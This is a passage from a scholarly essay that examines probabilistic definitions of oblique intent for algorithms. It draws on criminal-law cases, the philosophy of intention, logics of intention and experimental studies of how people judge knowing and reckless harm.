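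Without the condition, every aim would automatically pass the success test, because the probability of the payout given the payout is 1. The condition also needs to exclude the negation of an aim. The unreliable bomb fails to go off 98.5% of the time, so "the insurer does not pay" has a probability of 0.985 given the action and passes the action test at a threshold of 0.95. It would be absurd to say that the owner obliquely intends to go without the money he is trying to get. Disjointness rules this out because the payout is already an intended variable. For the same reason, a robot surgeon that operates to save a patient does not obliquely intend the patient's death, provided that the model has a single variable for whether the patient lives.

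However, the condition applies only to variables the agent aims at. With the unreliable bomb, the passengers survive with probability 0.985. The owner has no aim about whether they survive, so their survival passes the action test at the 0.95 threshold, while their deaths pass the success test. Taken literally, the definition implies that the owner obliquely intends the passengers both to live and to die.

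Ashton's worked example evidently contains a related mistake. After giving the definition, Ashton applies the action test to the reliable bomb and lists D = 0, meaning that the passengers do not die, among the outcomes that the owner obliquely intends. The paper's equations give D = 1, since the bomb is certain to work and an explosion is certain to kill everyone, and Ashton states D = 1 a little earlier in the paper.

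The same list includes the explosion and the bomb's presence on board. Ashton had earlier counted both as intended variables, so disjointness should exclude them from the list. The list does make sense on another reading, allowed by a footnote, in which the owner directly intends only the payout. The owner is answerable for the explosion on either reading. The last item is that he does not go shopping, which Ashton calls a slightly strange but unimportant side effect.

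### A sunrise and a sleeping guard

The verbal definition requires that the action, or the action together with the intended result, *cause* the side effect. The formulas do not include this requirement. They measure how probable the side effect is, and an outcome can be probable for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Suppose the plane model also has a variable for whether the sun rises tomorrow, with an equation that makes it depend only on astronomy. The sun rises in practically every setting in which the owner plants his bomb, and its rising is not one of his aims, so the sunrise passes the action test and counts as obliquely intended. A modeller could avoid this result by leaving the sunrise out, but other cases are harder to dismiss. If the owner knows that a stranger in a distant hospital will certainly die tonight, and the model includes that death, it also counts as obliquely intended.

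Ashton had ruled this out in the verbal paper, which requires any definition of intent to include a causal link. A football spectator, for example, cannot intend a result without believing that some action of theirs could affect it. The influence-diagram version has the same gap, which Ashton could have closed with a step from the restatement of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' definition of direct intent. That restatement begins by discarding every node with no decision upstream of it, but the definition of oblique intent does not.

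The success test also has a flaw. In another hypothetical case, a burglar can rob a warehouse only if the guard happens to be asleep. The burglar can't influence whether the guard sleeps, and the probability that he does is 0.1. The guard's sleep fails the action test, but it passes the success test with probability 1 because he is asleep whenever the burglary succeeds. Under the success test, if the burglary can succeed only on a night when the guard has had a stroke, the burglar obliquely intends the stroke.

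The fraction in the success test uses success as evidence, so it counts the preconditions of success along with its consequences. If we learn that the burglary succeeded, we can infer that the guard was asleep, but the success did not put him to sleep. The burglar benefits from something he did not bring about, as does the video algorithm whose user dozes off.

Intervening on the intended result instead of conditioning on it would repair the success test for the burglary, but for the plane it would work only if one intervened on the means and not on the end. Setting "the burglary succeeds" to true correctly leaves the guard's chance of being asleep at 0.1. Setting "the plane explodes" to true correctly results in the passengers' deaths, but setting "the insurer pays" to true does not change their chance of dying, because the payout does not cause their deaths. Ashton's verbal example does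 use the plane's destruction as the intended result, as the definition's causal wording requires.

### Adding a comparison

A simpler repair is to add a comparative test. On top of passing the action test or the success test, the side effect must be more probable given the action than it would have been given an alternative that was available to the agent:

P(X = x | a) > P(X = x | a′)

where a′ is the alternative. The following verdicts use a threshold of 0.95, and the alternative is to go shopping or, for the burglar, to stay at home.

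| Outcome | Probability given the action | Given success | Given the alternative | Action or success test | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, reliable bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths, unreliable bomb | 0.015 | 1 | 0 | Counts | Counts |
| Survival, unreliable bomb | 0.985 | 0 | 1 | Counts | Does not count |
| Sunrise | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Counts | Does not count |
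| Guard's sleep | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Counts | Does not count |

The comparison also removes the contradiction about the passengers, since planting even a bad bomb makes their survival less likely than going shopping would.

The comparison must use the probability given the action alone. The guard's chance of being asleep given a successful burglary is 1, and comparing that with his chance of being asleep when the burglar stays at home would make the action seem to have made a large difference. The unreliable bomb passes the comparison because it raises the probability of the deaths, though only from 0 to 0.015. It also passes the success test, because the deaths are nearly certain given success.

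The choice of alternative also matters. Compared with standing outside and shouting until the guard woke up, burgling the warehouse quietly makes the guard's sleep more likely, so the sleep again counts as intended. An agent with many options nearly always has one that makes a given outcome less likely, so a test that allows any alternative excludes very little. The natural choice is a default such as doing nothing, which Ashton mentions as a common reference action in definitions of direct intent.

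A harder problem arises when the action slightly changes the probability of a precondition of success. Suppose the burglar cuts the power, and the darkness raises the guard's chance of falling asleep from 0.10 to 0.11. The guard is still asleep in every successful burglary, so his sleep now counts as intended. Yet if cutting the power never wakes him, he would have been asleep anyway in ten of every eleven successes. One could instead require that, across the settings in which the agent succeeds, the probability that the side effect happens and would not have happened under the alternative is above C. This probability is 1/11 for the guard's sleep and 1 for the deaths from the unreliable bomb. Ward and colleagues use the same kind of setting-by-setting comparison to prove that an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

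But the stricter comparison is too lenient in other cases. Suppose the plane already has a 10% chance of a fatal engine failure, and the owner plants a reliable bomb. The bomb makes the difference between life and death in only 90% of settings, which is below the threshold, so the deaths do not count as intended. Under the simpler comparison they do count, because he has raised the probability of death from 0.1 to 1. The simpler comparison therefore seems preferable, even though it gives the wrong answer about the guard in the dark.

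Both versions can excuse an agent who brings about something that was going to happen regardless. In a last constructed variant, the owner knows that a rival's bomb will destroy the plane in mid-air at three o'clock. His insurance expires at noon, so he sets his own bomb for eleven. The passengers will die whatever he does, so he has not made their deaths more probable. But he has made it more probable that they die before noon, and a model with a variable for that outcome would count it as intended. As with the single variable for an explosion that kills everyone, the verdict depends on how finely the model distinguishes outcomes.

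### Comparison as a definition of aiming

Ashton's verbal paper already includes a comparison between actions, but in its definition of *direct* intent. Under this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, meaning that the agent desired the result, or implicit, meaning that some alternative action was foreseeably less likely to cause it. Ashton also quotes the philosopher Sander Beckers's condition that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if it failed to minimise the probability of being responsible for that outcome.

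Comparing an act with less risky alternatives is useful as an extra condition on near-certain side effects, but as a sufficient sign of aiming it covers far too many cases. The plane's owner could have gone shopping, which was less likely to kill the passengers, so under the implicit clause he directly intends their deaths and oblique intent is not needed. The same is true of an owner whose plane is full of parachutists. A driver who takes the car to work when she could have walked would directly intend to run somebody over, provided she foresees that it might happen. The clause sets no minimum probability that would exclude her case, since it requires only that the probability be higher than it had to be.

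Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong and answers that it reflects what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's intent directly. If someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, a court will hardly believe that he did not aim to harm them. That is a good reason to infer an aim when the harm is overwhelmingly likely and the act has no other obvious point, but not whenever an act avoidably increases risk.

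### Later work

Ashton later restores the causal condition in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022). The paper first identifies everything the agent intends, including the necessary means, and then defines side effects as the remaining values of variables that are "causally dependent on a policy". This excludes the sunrise and the guard's sleep, but not the passengers' survival of the unreliable bomb. Their survival depends on what the owner does, so that case still needs a comparison.

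In the 2022 procedure, Ashton also no longer counts any side effect as intended, however probable it is. Ashton instead classifies almost certain side effects under "knowledge", as the Model Penal Code does. A side effect's probability still helps determine how culpable the agent is.

Other researchers have developed comparative measures without starting from oblique intent. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes examining an agent after a harmful event to determine whether it acted consistently with an intention to harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes the same approach and defines P_min as the lowest probability of reaching an outcome that any policy could have achieved. For the sunrise, P_min is no lower than the actual probability, so the agent had no influence over it. But both papers use "intention" for the state of the world that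 an agent plans towards, and probabilities alone cannot distinguish such a state from its side effects. With the reliable bomb, the payout and the deaths both go from impossible to certain when the owner acts, so a purely comparative measure treats them alike.

Most formal definitions written since 2021 cover only direct intent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to situations with several agents and keeps the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition by Ward and colleagues to someone's reasons for designing an algorithm in a certain way.

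Legal writers have taken up the idea more readily than the inequalities. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) draws on Ashton to discuss whether a chatbot can intend to manipulate its users, and suggests that one can impute this intention through the indirect intent of the system's designer. Its example is a social media algorithm whose designer directly intends to show people interesting content, and may indirectly intend to draw their attention away from other activities. A test of the designer's intent would use what the designer expected the algorithm to do, whereas Ashton's tests use the probabilities that the algorithm assigns when it acts.

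## Whether near-certain foresight amounts to intention

Ashton's 2021 tests count the passengers' deaths as intended, while the 2022 procedure classifies them as caused knowingly. Choosing between these treatments requires distinguishing two claims. The identity claim is that a near-certain side effect is intended, so the plane's owner intends to kill his passengers. The parity claim is that he is as culpable as if he had intended to kill them. Someone can accept only the parity claim, holding that the owner did not intend the deaths but deserves the same punishment as a man who did. Most arguments for counting near-certain side effects as intended support only the parity claim.

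### The case from Bentham to Williams

The term "oblique intention" goes back to Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he observed that an intention may concern an act or its consequences. In a passage Duff quotes, Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and it "appeared likely", but the prospect did not help move him to act.

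Henry Sidgwick took a similar view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He recommended that in exact moral or legal discussion "intention" should cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. In his example, which is close to the plane bomb, a nihilist blows up a train to kill an emperor. Sidgwick thought it absurd to say that the nihilist did not intend to kill the other people on board. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whose 1987 article *Oblique Intention* is Ashton's source for the dentist example, would count only consequences that the person foresees as practically certain.

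The case for counting near-certain foresight as intention relies on three points about someone like the plane's owner. He controls whether the passengers die, since they will live if he doesn't plant the bomb. He accepts their deaths, since he has thought about them and goes ahead anyway. And if only his aims mattered, he could escape judgement by naming a harmless one.

Control makes him answerable for the deaths, but it does not distinguish what he intends from what he merely risks. A driver also controls whether she risks hitting a pedestrian, since she can choose not to drive, but she does not intend to hit anyone by driving.

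Acceptance is more promising, because it explains why near-certainty matters. Duff points out that someone who thinks a death probable can still hope that it will not happen, and might not have acted if he had been sure of it. Someone who is sure can't truly hope otherwise, and by acting he shows that he is fully willing to kill for the sake of his aim. But being willing to cause a death is different from acting in order to cause it.

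Roderick Chisholm tried to close this gap with a principle he called the diffusiveness of intention. If a rational person intends to bring about one thing and believes that doing so will also bring about another, then he intends to bring about the two together. In Duff's illustration, a hunter shoots a stag knowing that the shot will also kill the king. On Chisholm's principle, the hunter intends "the death of the stag and the death of the king", although Chisholm did not conclude that the hunter intends the king's death by itself. Duff thinks that even this goes too far, because "and" suggests that the hunter is trying to do both, and that it would be more accurate to say that the hunter intends to kill the stag despite the fact that the king will die.

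Duff discusses a real case that raises the worry about escape. Steane was trapped in Germany with his family when the Second World War broke out, and he made radio broadcasts for the Germans under threat. An English court later convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy, "with intent to assist the enemy". The appeal court overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to keep his family out of a concentration camp. Critics replied that, by the same reasoning, a court would have to acquit someone who broadcast for money. They would rather say that Steane intended to assist the enemy, but excuse him because of the threats.

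Ashton uses the same argument to show that the law needs a concept of oblique intent. The argument gives a good reason to convict the paid broadcaster, but an offence of *knowingly* assisting the enemy would cover him just as well. Sidgwick reasoned the same way. He began with the point that people cannot avoid responsibility for bad consequences by saying they did not desire them, and inferred that "intention" should include those consequences. This is a recommendation about how to use the word, and it rests on the parity claim.

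### What an intention does

Duff's test for intending an effect is whether the action would have failed, at least in part, had the effect not occurred. A man named Barrett exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape, killing twelve people who lived nearby. His plan would have gone no worse if nobody had died, so on Duff's test he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain of them. The same is true of the plane's owner.

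Duff nevertheless thinks that Barrett, if he was certain, killed those people intentionally and that such a killing should count as murder. On Duff's account, people act intentionally when they bring about what they intend, but also when they knowingly cause something they had a reason not to cause. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn leaves marks, but it is odd to say they marked the snow intentionally unless there was some reason to leave it alone. Duff thus accepts the parity claim for killing without accepting the identity claim.

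Duff treats foresight as equivalent to intention in some cases but not all. He would keep the English rule that an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder, but only for people who act in order to injure. Foreseeing the injury as certain would not be enough.

The failure test is hard to apply when the aim could hardly be achieved without the side effect. Duff imagines someone who beheads a person to try out a new guillotine and claims not to have intended the death. The claim is absurd, although the victim's survival would not have made the guillotine a failure. Duff is inclined to say the same of a man who blows up a full plane in mid-air, perhaps because destroying a plane includes destroying what is in it, but admits uncertainty. As with the single variable for an explosion that kills everyone, even a slight chance of survival would make the aim and the side effect distinct,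 so these cases give little support to a probability threshold.

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued from the role of intentions in planning that foreseeing a near-certain effect is not the same as intending it. He compared two bombers who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows, with the same certainty as Terror Bomber, that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. After worrying about this, he has decided that destroying the factory is worth it.

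Their plans differ in three ways:

- **Working out means.** Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full. Strategic Bomber has to work out only how to hit the factory.
- **Ruling out other plans.** Suppose a useful troop movement would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber cannot order it without giving up his plan, but Strategic Bomber can.
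- **Persisting.** If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would aim at that building. Strategic Bomber would still aim at the factory.

Raising the probability of the deaths does not give them any of the roles in Strategic Bomber's plan that Bratman assigns to intended effects. The same is true in the plane case. The owner must work out how to get his bomb past security, but not how to stop people surviving. If the airline moved the passengers to another flight, he would not plant a second bomb on it. Bratman's argument does not settle whether Terror Bomber acts worse than Strategic Bomber, which is a question for the doctrine of double effect.

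Someone who holds that near-certain foresight is intention can reply that Bratman has described one useful sense of "intend" and that courts need another. But this concedes that foreseeing an outcome and aiming at it are different states of mind. They are then proposing only to call both states intention, and they must justify this by arguing that the two are equally culpable.

Bratman's argument also assumes that the agent plans, but some artificial agents do not. Model-free reinforcement learning systems learn from rewards by trial and error, then select an action for each situation without predicting its results. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such systems can still have intentions, much as people do when they act from habit. If so, means-end reasoning cannot be what separates these systems' aims from their side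 effects. Duff's test might still separate them, since a system's reward gives some indication of which outcomes need not occur for it to succeed.

### How logics of intention handle side effects

Logicians face the same difficulty when they try to state what a rational agent must intend, given its other intentions. A simple rule is closure under believed consequences, which means that an agent who intends one thing and believes it will bring about another also intends the second. This is the identity claim in logical form. Most logicians of intention reject it because it counts too many consequences as intended, which they call the problem of side effects.

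In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque use the example of a patient who goes to the dentist for a filling and believes that it will hurt. They assume that he does not intend the pain. Ashton, following Williams, uses almost the same example to show someone who does intend the pain, obliquely.

In Cohen and Levesque's model, an agent chooses among the futures it believes possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen. If a dental patient chooses to have a filling, and every future he believes possible with a filling includes pain, then pain is among his goals. Cohen and Levesque avoid calling the pain intended by requiring that an intended goal persist until the agent believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. The patient's goal of pain doesn't meet this requirement, because he would drop it if he learned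 of a better anaesthetic. However, this works only if he might change his mind about whether fillings hurt. If he never will, pain stays among his goals for as long as the filling does.

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that even a much weaker rule is too strong, namely that an agent who intends one thing must also intend anything the agent knows to be true in exactly the same circumstances. In one of their examples, a customer asks a ticket clerk for train (2;13), a code the clerk knows stands for platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends the customer to have a ticket for that train, but does not intend the customer to leave from platform 2 or at 13:00, because the clerk is not trying to settle the platform or the time.

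In another example, a patient is certain to lose his teeth without treatment but has a 50% chance of keeping them with it. If he accepts the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth, but not to have a 50% chance of losing them. These two descriptions would be hard to distinguish in a causal model, because it would normally have one variable for the patient's chances, and both descriptions refer to the same value of it.

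Khaitovich and Özgün solve this by adding a second condition. An agent intends an outcome only if the outcome holds in every future that would satisfy the agent's intentions and also answers part of the problem the agent is trying to solve. The clerk's problem is which ticket to hand over, and the departure time answers no part of it, so the clerk does not intend the departure time.

The difficulty is deciding what the agent's problem includes. Strategic Bomber worried about the children before deciding. If his problem included whether they would die, then under this logic he intends their deaths, while a callous bomber who never considered them does not. Intention defined this way would be a poor basis for deciding who is more culpable.

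A probability threshold counts even more outcomes as intended than closure under believed consequences does. Closure starts from something the agent intends and adds what the agent believes it will bring about. The action test counts any outcome outside the agent's aims whose probability is above C. Whatever follows logically from a counted side effect is at least as probable, so it passes too. Adding the comparative test excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, but it does not exclude the marks in the snow, since the walker could have taken the path.

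The threshold also conflicts with a principle that Khaitovich and Özgün want to keep, that someone who intends each of two things intends both together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an explosion has a 0.96 chance of killing the pilot and an independent 0.96 chance of killing the co-pilot. With a threshold of 0.95, the owner intends each death. But the chance that both die is about 0.92, so he does not intend both deaths together.

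These results are a problem for the threshold if it is meant to identify what an agent intends, because intentions have to fit together to guide a plan. They matter much less if the threshold only identifies harms to treat like intended ones, because no offence covers marking snow and a court can consider each pilot's death separately.

### The chairman experiment

Ordinary speakers are more willing than logicians to call a side effect intentional, but mainly when it is bad. Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by giving 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The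 company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

Of the people who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018 in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry among several thousand participants.

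The chairman expects the side effect equally in both stories, and in both he cares only about profit. The action test and the success test therefore give the same result for harming the environment as for helping it. So does the comparative test, because starting the programme makes each outcome more probable than doing nothing would. No rule that uses only probabilities can match what most of these people said.

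Duff had described a similar asymmetry in 1990. In his example, someone opens a factory in an area of high unemployment because labour is cheap there, knowing that this will benefit the unemployed. Duff holds that the owner does not benefit them intentionally, although a harm the owner foresaw equally clearly could be intentional. He does not regard this as a mistake, because calling an action intentional means holding the agent answerable for it, and people must answer for harm they expect to do but earn no credit for benefits they were not trying to bring about.

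This makes "intentionally" partly a moral term. An examiner who fails a bad thesis may know that doing so will ruin the student's career. Two observers could agree about every probability and still disagree about whether the examiner ruins the career intentionally, because one of them thinks examiners should consider only the quality of the work.

Ashton and Franklin, by contrast, mention the Knobe effect as a bias in the ordinary concept of intent. Legal training does not seem to stop people from being influenced by how bad an outcome is. *Not as Bad as Painted?* discusses an earlier finding by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) that legal experts see an action as more intentional when its side effects are very bad than when they are only somewhat bad. This looks troubling because courts are meant to assess the defendant's state of mind, not the size of the damage. The paper suggests that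 the finding may be a form of the Knobe effect, and that the effect is compatible with certain legal criteria for intention.

Knobe's participants judged whether the chairman acted intentionally. On Duff's account, he could do so without intending any harm, so the participants' answers are weak evidence that near-certain foresight amounts to intention. They are better evidence that a rule about side effects needs a list of harms as well as a threshold. Criminal offences already provide such a list, but anyone writing a rule for an artificial agent has to supply one.

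### Knowledge as a category of its own

If near-certain foresight differs from intention but is often just as culpable, the law can give it a separate name and still treat the two alike. The Model Penal Code calls it knowledge rather than purpose, but treats both knowing and purposeful killings as murder.

Lawmakers have good reason not to treat near-certain side effects as intended under some rules. Ashton and Franklin note that competition law often prohibits behaviour intended to drive other companies out of business. A firm with a much better product may be practically certain that a rival will close. If that certainty counted as intention, the firm could break the law just by competing well.

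Ashton cites another example from United States discrimination law, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a law with a racially discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if it also has a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the court explained that such a purpose requires lawmakers to have acted because of the effect and not merely in spite of it. This is close to Duff's distinction between intending an outcome and acting despite it.

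Ashton's work has moved towards treating near-certain foresight as a separate category. In the 2021 paper on definitions of intent for algorithms, Ashton ranks oblique intent below direct intent but says the two are often equally culpable.

Ashton (2022) starts from the medical meaning of "side effect", a reaction secondary to a treatment's intended effect, and argues that nobody can identify an algorithm's side effects without first knowing its purpose. Ashton also worries that engineers quietly lower responsibility for a harm when they call it a side effect, and proposes grading the harm by what the agent foresaw. The grade below knowledge is recklessness, where the agent foresaw the harm as possible and carried on, followed by negligence, where the agent didn't foresee the harm but a reasonable person would have.

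Ashton now agrees with Ward and colleagues on the identity claim. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, which leaves the parity claim open. Ashton ranks knowledge below purpose, and Ashton and Franklin write that the law punishes intentional harm more than harm done knowingly. But this ranking does not settle the penalty for every offence. The Model Penal Code, for example, classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder.

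If knowledge is a separate category from intention, people who write rules can forget to mention it. A rule that forbids an artificial agent to cause death intentionally would not cover one that acted like the plane's owner unless the rule's author added "or knowingly". A wide definition of intention would cover that agent automatically, but it would also cover one that acted like the successful competitor unless the author made an exception. For agents that could do serious harm in pursuit of a harmless goal, forgetting to include knowledge seems more dangerous than forgetting the exception. But that mistake is easy to avoid, and the narrower definition distinguishes two states of mind that lead an agent to behave differently when circumstances change. Under either definition, someone has to decide how probable a side effect must be before the agent counts as knowing that it will happen.

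## Where to set the threshold and whose probability to use

Neither the English courts nor Ashton offer a number for that decision. Extreme values do give plainly bad results, though, which narrows the range.

### What goes wrong at either end

No probability exceeds 1, so nothing passes either test at C = 1. Values just below 1 exclude almost every real consequence. Suppose, for example, that the plane owner's bomb works 99% of the time and that one explosion in a thousand leaves a survivor. The probability that everyone dies is then about 0.989 given the action and 0.999 given success. With C at 0.9995, the deaths fail both tests, so they don't count as intended even though they are nearly certain if the bomb works.

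A very high threshold also favours agents with detailed models. An owner who assumes that bombs always work and explosions always kill gives the deaths a probability of 1, while one who has considered loose wires and lucky survivors gives them 0.989. At C = 0.9995, only the first owner counts as intending the deaths, although both plant the same bomb for the same reason.

At the other end, C = 0.5 would revive the direction that the House of Lords rejected in *Moloney*, under which a person intends whatever he foresees will probably happen. Suppose a surgeon removes a tumour knowing that there is a 60% chance the patient will lose the hearing in one ear. The deafness passes the action test at 0.5, and it passes the comparative test because it would be less likely without the operation. The surgeon would therefore count as intending to deafen the patient, as would every other surgeon who performs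 the operation competently.

The surgeon is not even reckless. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, which Ashton quotes, requires a risk that is both substantial and "unjustifiable", and the surgeon's risk is justified. Because a probability threshold does not take justification into account, setting it low enough to cover ordinary risks assigns a graver kind of fault to people whom the law would not blame at all.

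The action test contradicts itself when the threshold C is below one half. At C = 0.4, a side effect with a probability of 0.45 counts as intended, and so does its failure to happen, which has a probability of 0.55.

Ashton objects to any fixed level of risk as a test of recklessness, since a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. The objection has less force against a fixed C. Someone who is nearly certain to break a window breaks it knowingly, and the law can reflect how little a window matters by making the offence minor. A single value could therefore work, but the argument doesn't show which one, since anything from about 0.8 to 0.99 would avoid the problems above. The only number Ashton reports from legal writing on intention comes from Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass, who study contract law and suggest that a promise should by default convey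 at least a 50% chance that the promisor will perform. That doesn't help in choosing C, because it concerns how likely people are to do what they say they will, not how likely their actions are to have side effects.

### "Barring some unforeseen intervention"

Lord Lane's direction in *Nedrick* avoids the choice of a number by telling jurors which doubts to ignore. In the notation of the action test, it asks whether

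P(X = x | a, N) is practically 1

where N is the set of settings in which nothing intervenes to upset the normal course of events.

Another constructed case shows the difference. The bomb is on a timer and always works, but there is an 8% chance that a sick passenger forces the pilot to land early. If that happens, everyone gets off before the plane explodes on the runway, and the insurer still pays. The deaths have a probability of 0.92, both given the action and given success, so they fail both tests at C = 0.95. A jury following Lord Lane could set the early landing aside as an unforeseen intervention and conclude that the deaths were virtually certain.

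The word "unforeseen" is a poor fit for artificial agents, though. If an agent's causal model has a variable for early landings, the agent has foreseen them, and the more thorough the model, the fewer interventions remain unforeseen. The wording the Law Commission proposed in 2015 refers instead to an "extraordinary" intervention, which is better because an event can be extraordinary even if the agent has thought of it.

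Someone must still decide which settings are extraordinary. If the criterion is rarity, that decision requires another probability threshold. An early landing with a probability of 8% may be rare enough to ignore, but it is unclear whether one with a probability of 20% would be. N also cannot simply mean that everything goes as the agent expects. If airport staff search every plane and find most bombs, a successful search is the normal course of events. N must also be probable, because otherwise a prosecutor could treat almost any harm as certain by calling every lucky escape extraordinary.

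A rule could combine the condition and the number by listing the kinds of rescue that an agent may not rely on, removing the settings where they occur, and applying C to what is left. The modeller would then have to defend each exclusion separately, which seems easier than defending a choice between 0.92 and 0.95.

### Two probabilities and the cost of error

The threshold C, such as 0.95, applies to q, the probability that the agent gave to the effect. A standard of proof such as "beyond reasonable doubt" applies instead to r, the probability, on the evidence, that the agent intended the effect. An assassin who fires from far away may think he will probably miss, so q is low, but a court that has read his diary may still put r close to 1.

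On the evidential reading of *Woollin*, foresight is only evidence of intention, so a verdict can be right or wrong about a further fact. In that case, decision theory gives a limit on r. Let F be the cost of wrongly finding that an agent intended a harm, and M the cost of wrongly finding that it did not. A finding of intention has an expected cost of (1 − r) × F, and the opposite finding has an expected cost of r × M. The first is smaller when

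r > F ÷ (F + M)

If a wrongful finding of intention and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the wrongful finding is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

Getting from r to C also requires knowing how strongly foresight indicates intention. Suppose 70% of people who foresee a death with probability 0.9 intend it, and 95% of those who foresee it with probability 0.98 do. With errors weighted 19 to 1, C would then be 0.98. If the share who intend the death reached 95% at a foreseen probability of 0.8, C would be 0.8. C would be 0.95, the same as r, only if q happened to equal r at that point, and there is no general reason why it should.

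This method may not give any threshold in the case of the plane's owner, which is the kind that oblique intent was meant to cover. Suppose that a fifth of people who bomb their own planes for the insurance also want somebody on board dead. All of them foresee the deaths as certain, including those who want only the money, so learning that this owner foresaw the deaths leaves r at 0.2, far below 0.95.

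The right threshold also depends on how the finding will be used. Ashton suggests that a court could apply the definition of oblique intent after the fact, and that an algorithm could use it to restrict its own planning. For a filter that blocks plans, a false alarm might cause only a short delay, while a miss could kill someone. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.05. A filter that used the court's 0.95 would let through many plans that it should block.

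The derivation can't set C if foresight constitutes intention, as on the definitional reading. Suppose everyone agrees that the owner put the probability of the deaths at 0.93. Until somebody chooses C, there is no fact about whether he intended them, so a verdict can't be wrong about it, and the harm from wrong verdicts can't determine C. A court can still be wrong about q, and the derivation can then be used to work out how sure it must be that q was above C. Lord Lane's direction includes both the required confidence and the threshold, since jurors must be *sure* that the defendant recognised a *virtual certainty*.

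Choosing C on this reading means deciding which foreseen harms deserve the same treatment as intended ones. The rule's bad effects also matter, since a low C might, for example, deter surgeons from useful operations. But that deterrence would come from applying the rule correctly, so a ratio between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals does not measure it.

### Where people draw the line

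If ordinary people saw a sharp difference between knowing that a harm will happen and merely risking it, the probability at which they saw it would be a natural candidate for the threshold C. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people see the difference at all. Its online experiments, run in 2010, had 1,326 participants from 47 American states.

The researchers wrote 30 short stories in which a man called John causes some harm. In one, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which John acts purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. The stories were three sentences long, and only the middle sentence differed in substance between versions. Participants read only one version of each story. The researchers also asked nine professors of criminal law to check the stories, and the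 professors identified the intended state of mind 84% of the time.

In the first experiment, 196 people rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9, without seeing legal definitions. They punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm less and blameless harm least, as the Model Penal Code assumes. But their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they punished reckless harm more. Showing other participants the Code's definitions, either once or throughout, did not clear up the confusion.

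Another 201 people could see the definitions and only had to say which one fitted. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Participants might have assigned the same punishments even if they had distinguished knowing from reckless harm. In a last experiment, participants sorted some stories by state of mind and then rated punishment for others. Even those who had sorted at least three-quarters correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm. In Colorado at the time, though, a knowing killing carried 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried two to six years and might bring only probation.

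The wording of the stories may explain part of the result. Some reckless versions described the harm as "very likely", which is close to certain. Others said that John "simply doesn't care" or decides to risk it, while the knowing versions did not. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been punishing this attitude. If so, callousness about a less likely harm can seem as bad as accepting a near-certain one, and a probability threshold cannot reflect that.

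The experiments also used phrases rather than numbers, so they could not have located C. Shen and colleagues ask whether "practically certain" means close to 100%, 90% or perhaps only 80%. They suggest clearer jury instructions, new definitions, or abandoning the distinction, possibly only for homicide.

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, did use numerical probabilities. They scanned the brains of 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through an imaginary checkpoint. On each trial, participants saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband, and the one they would carry was chosen at random. With one suitcase, they knew they would be carrying the contraband. With two to five, the probability fell to 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 or 0.2. The chance of a search varied separately, from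 0 to 80%.

The researchers then trained a statistical classifier to tell from the scans whether a participant had been in the knowing situation or a reckless one. Among the 20 participants who learned the risk of a search before they saw the suitcases, it had some success:

| Knowing compared with a probability of | Correct classifications | Better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.3% | Not significantly |
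| 0.33 | 79.6% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 75.7% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 71% | Yes |

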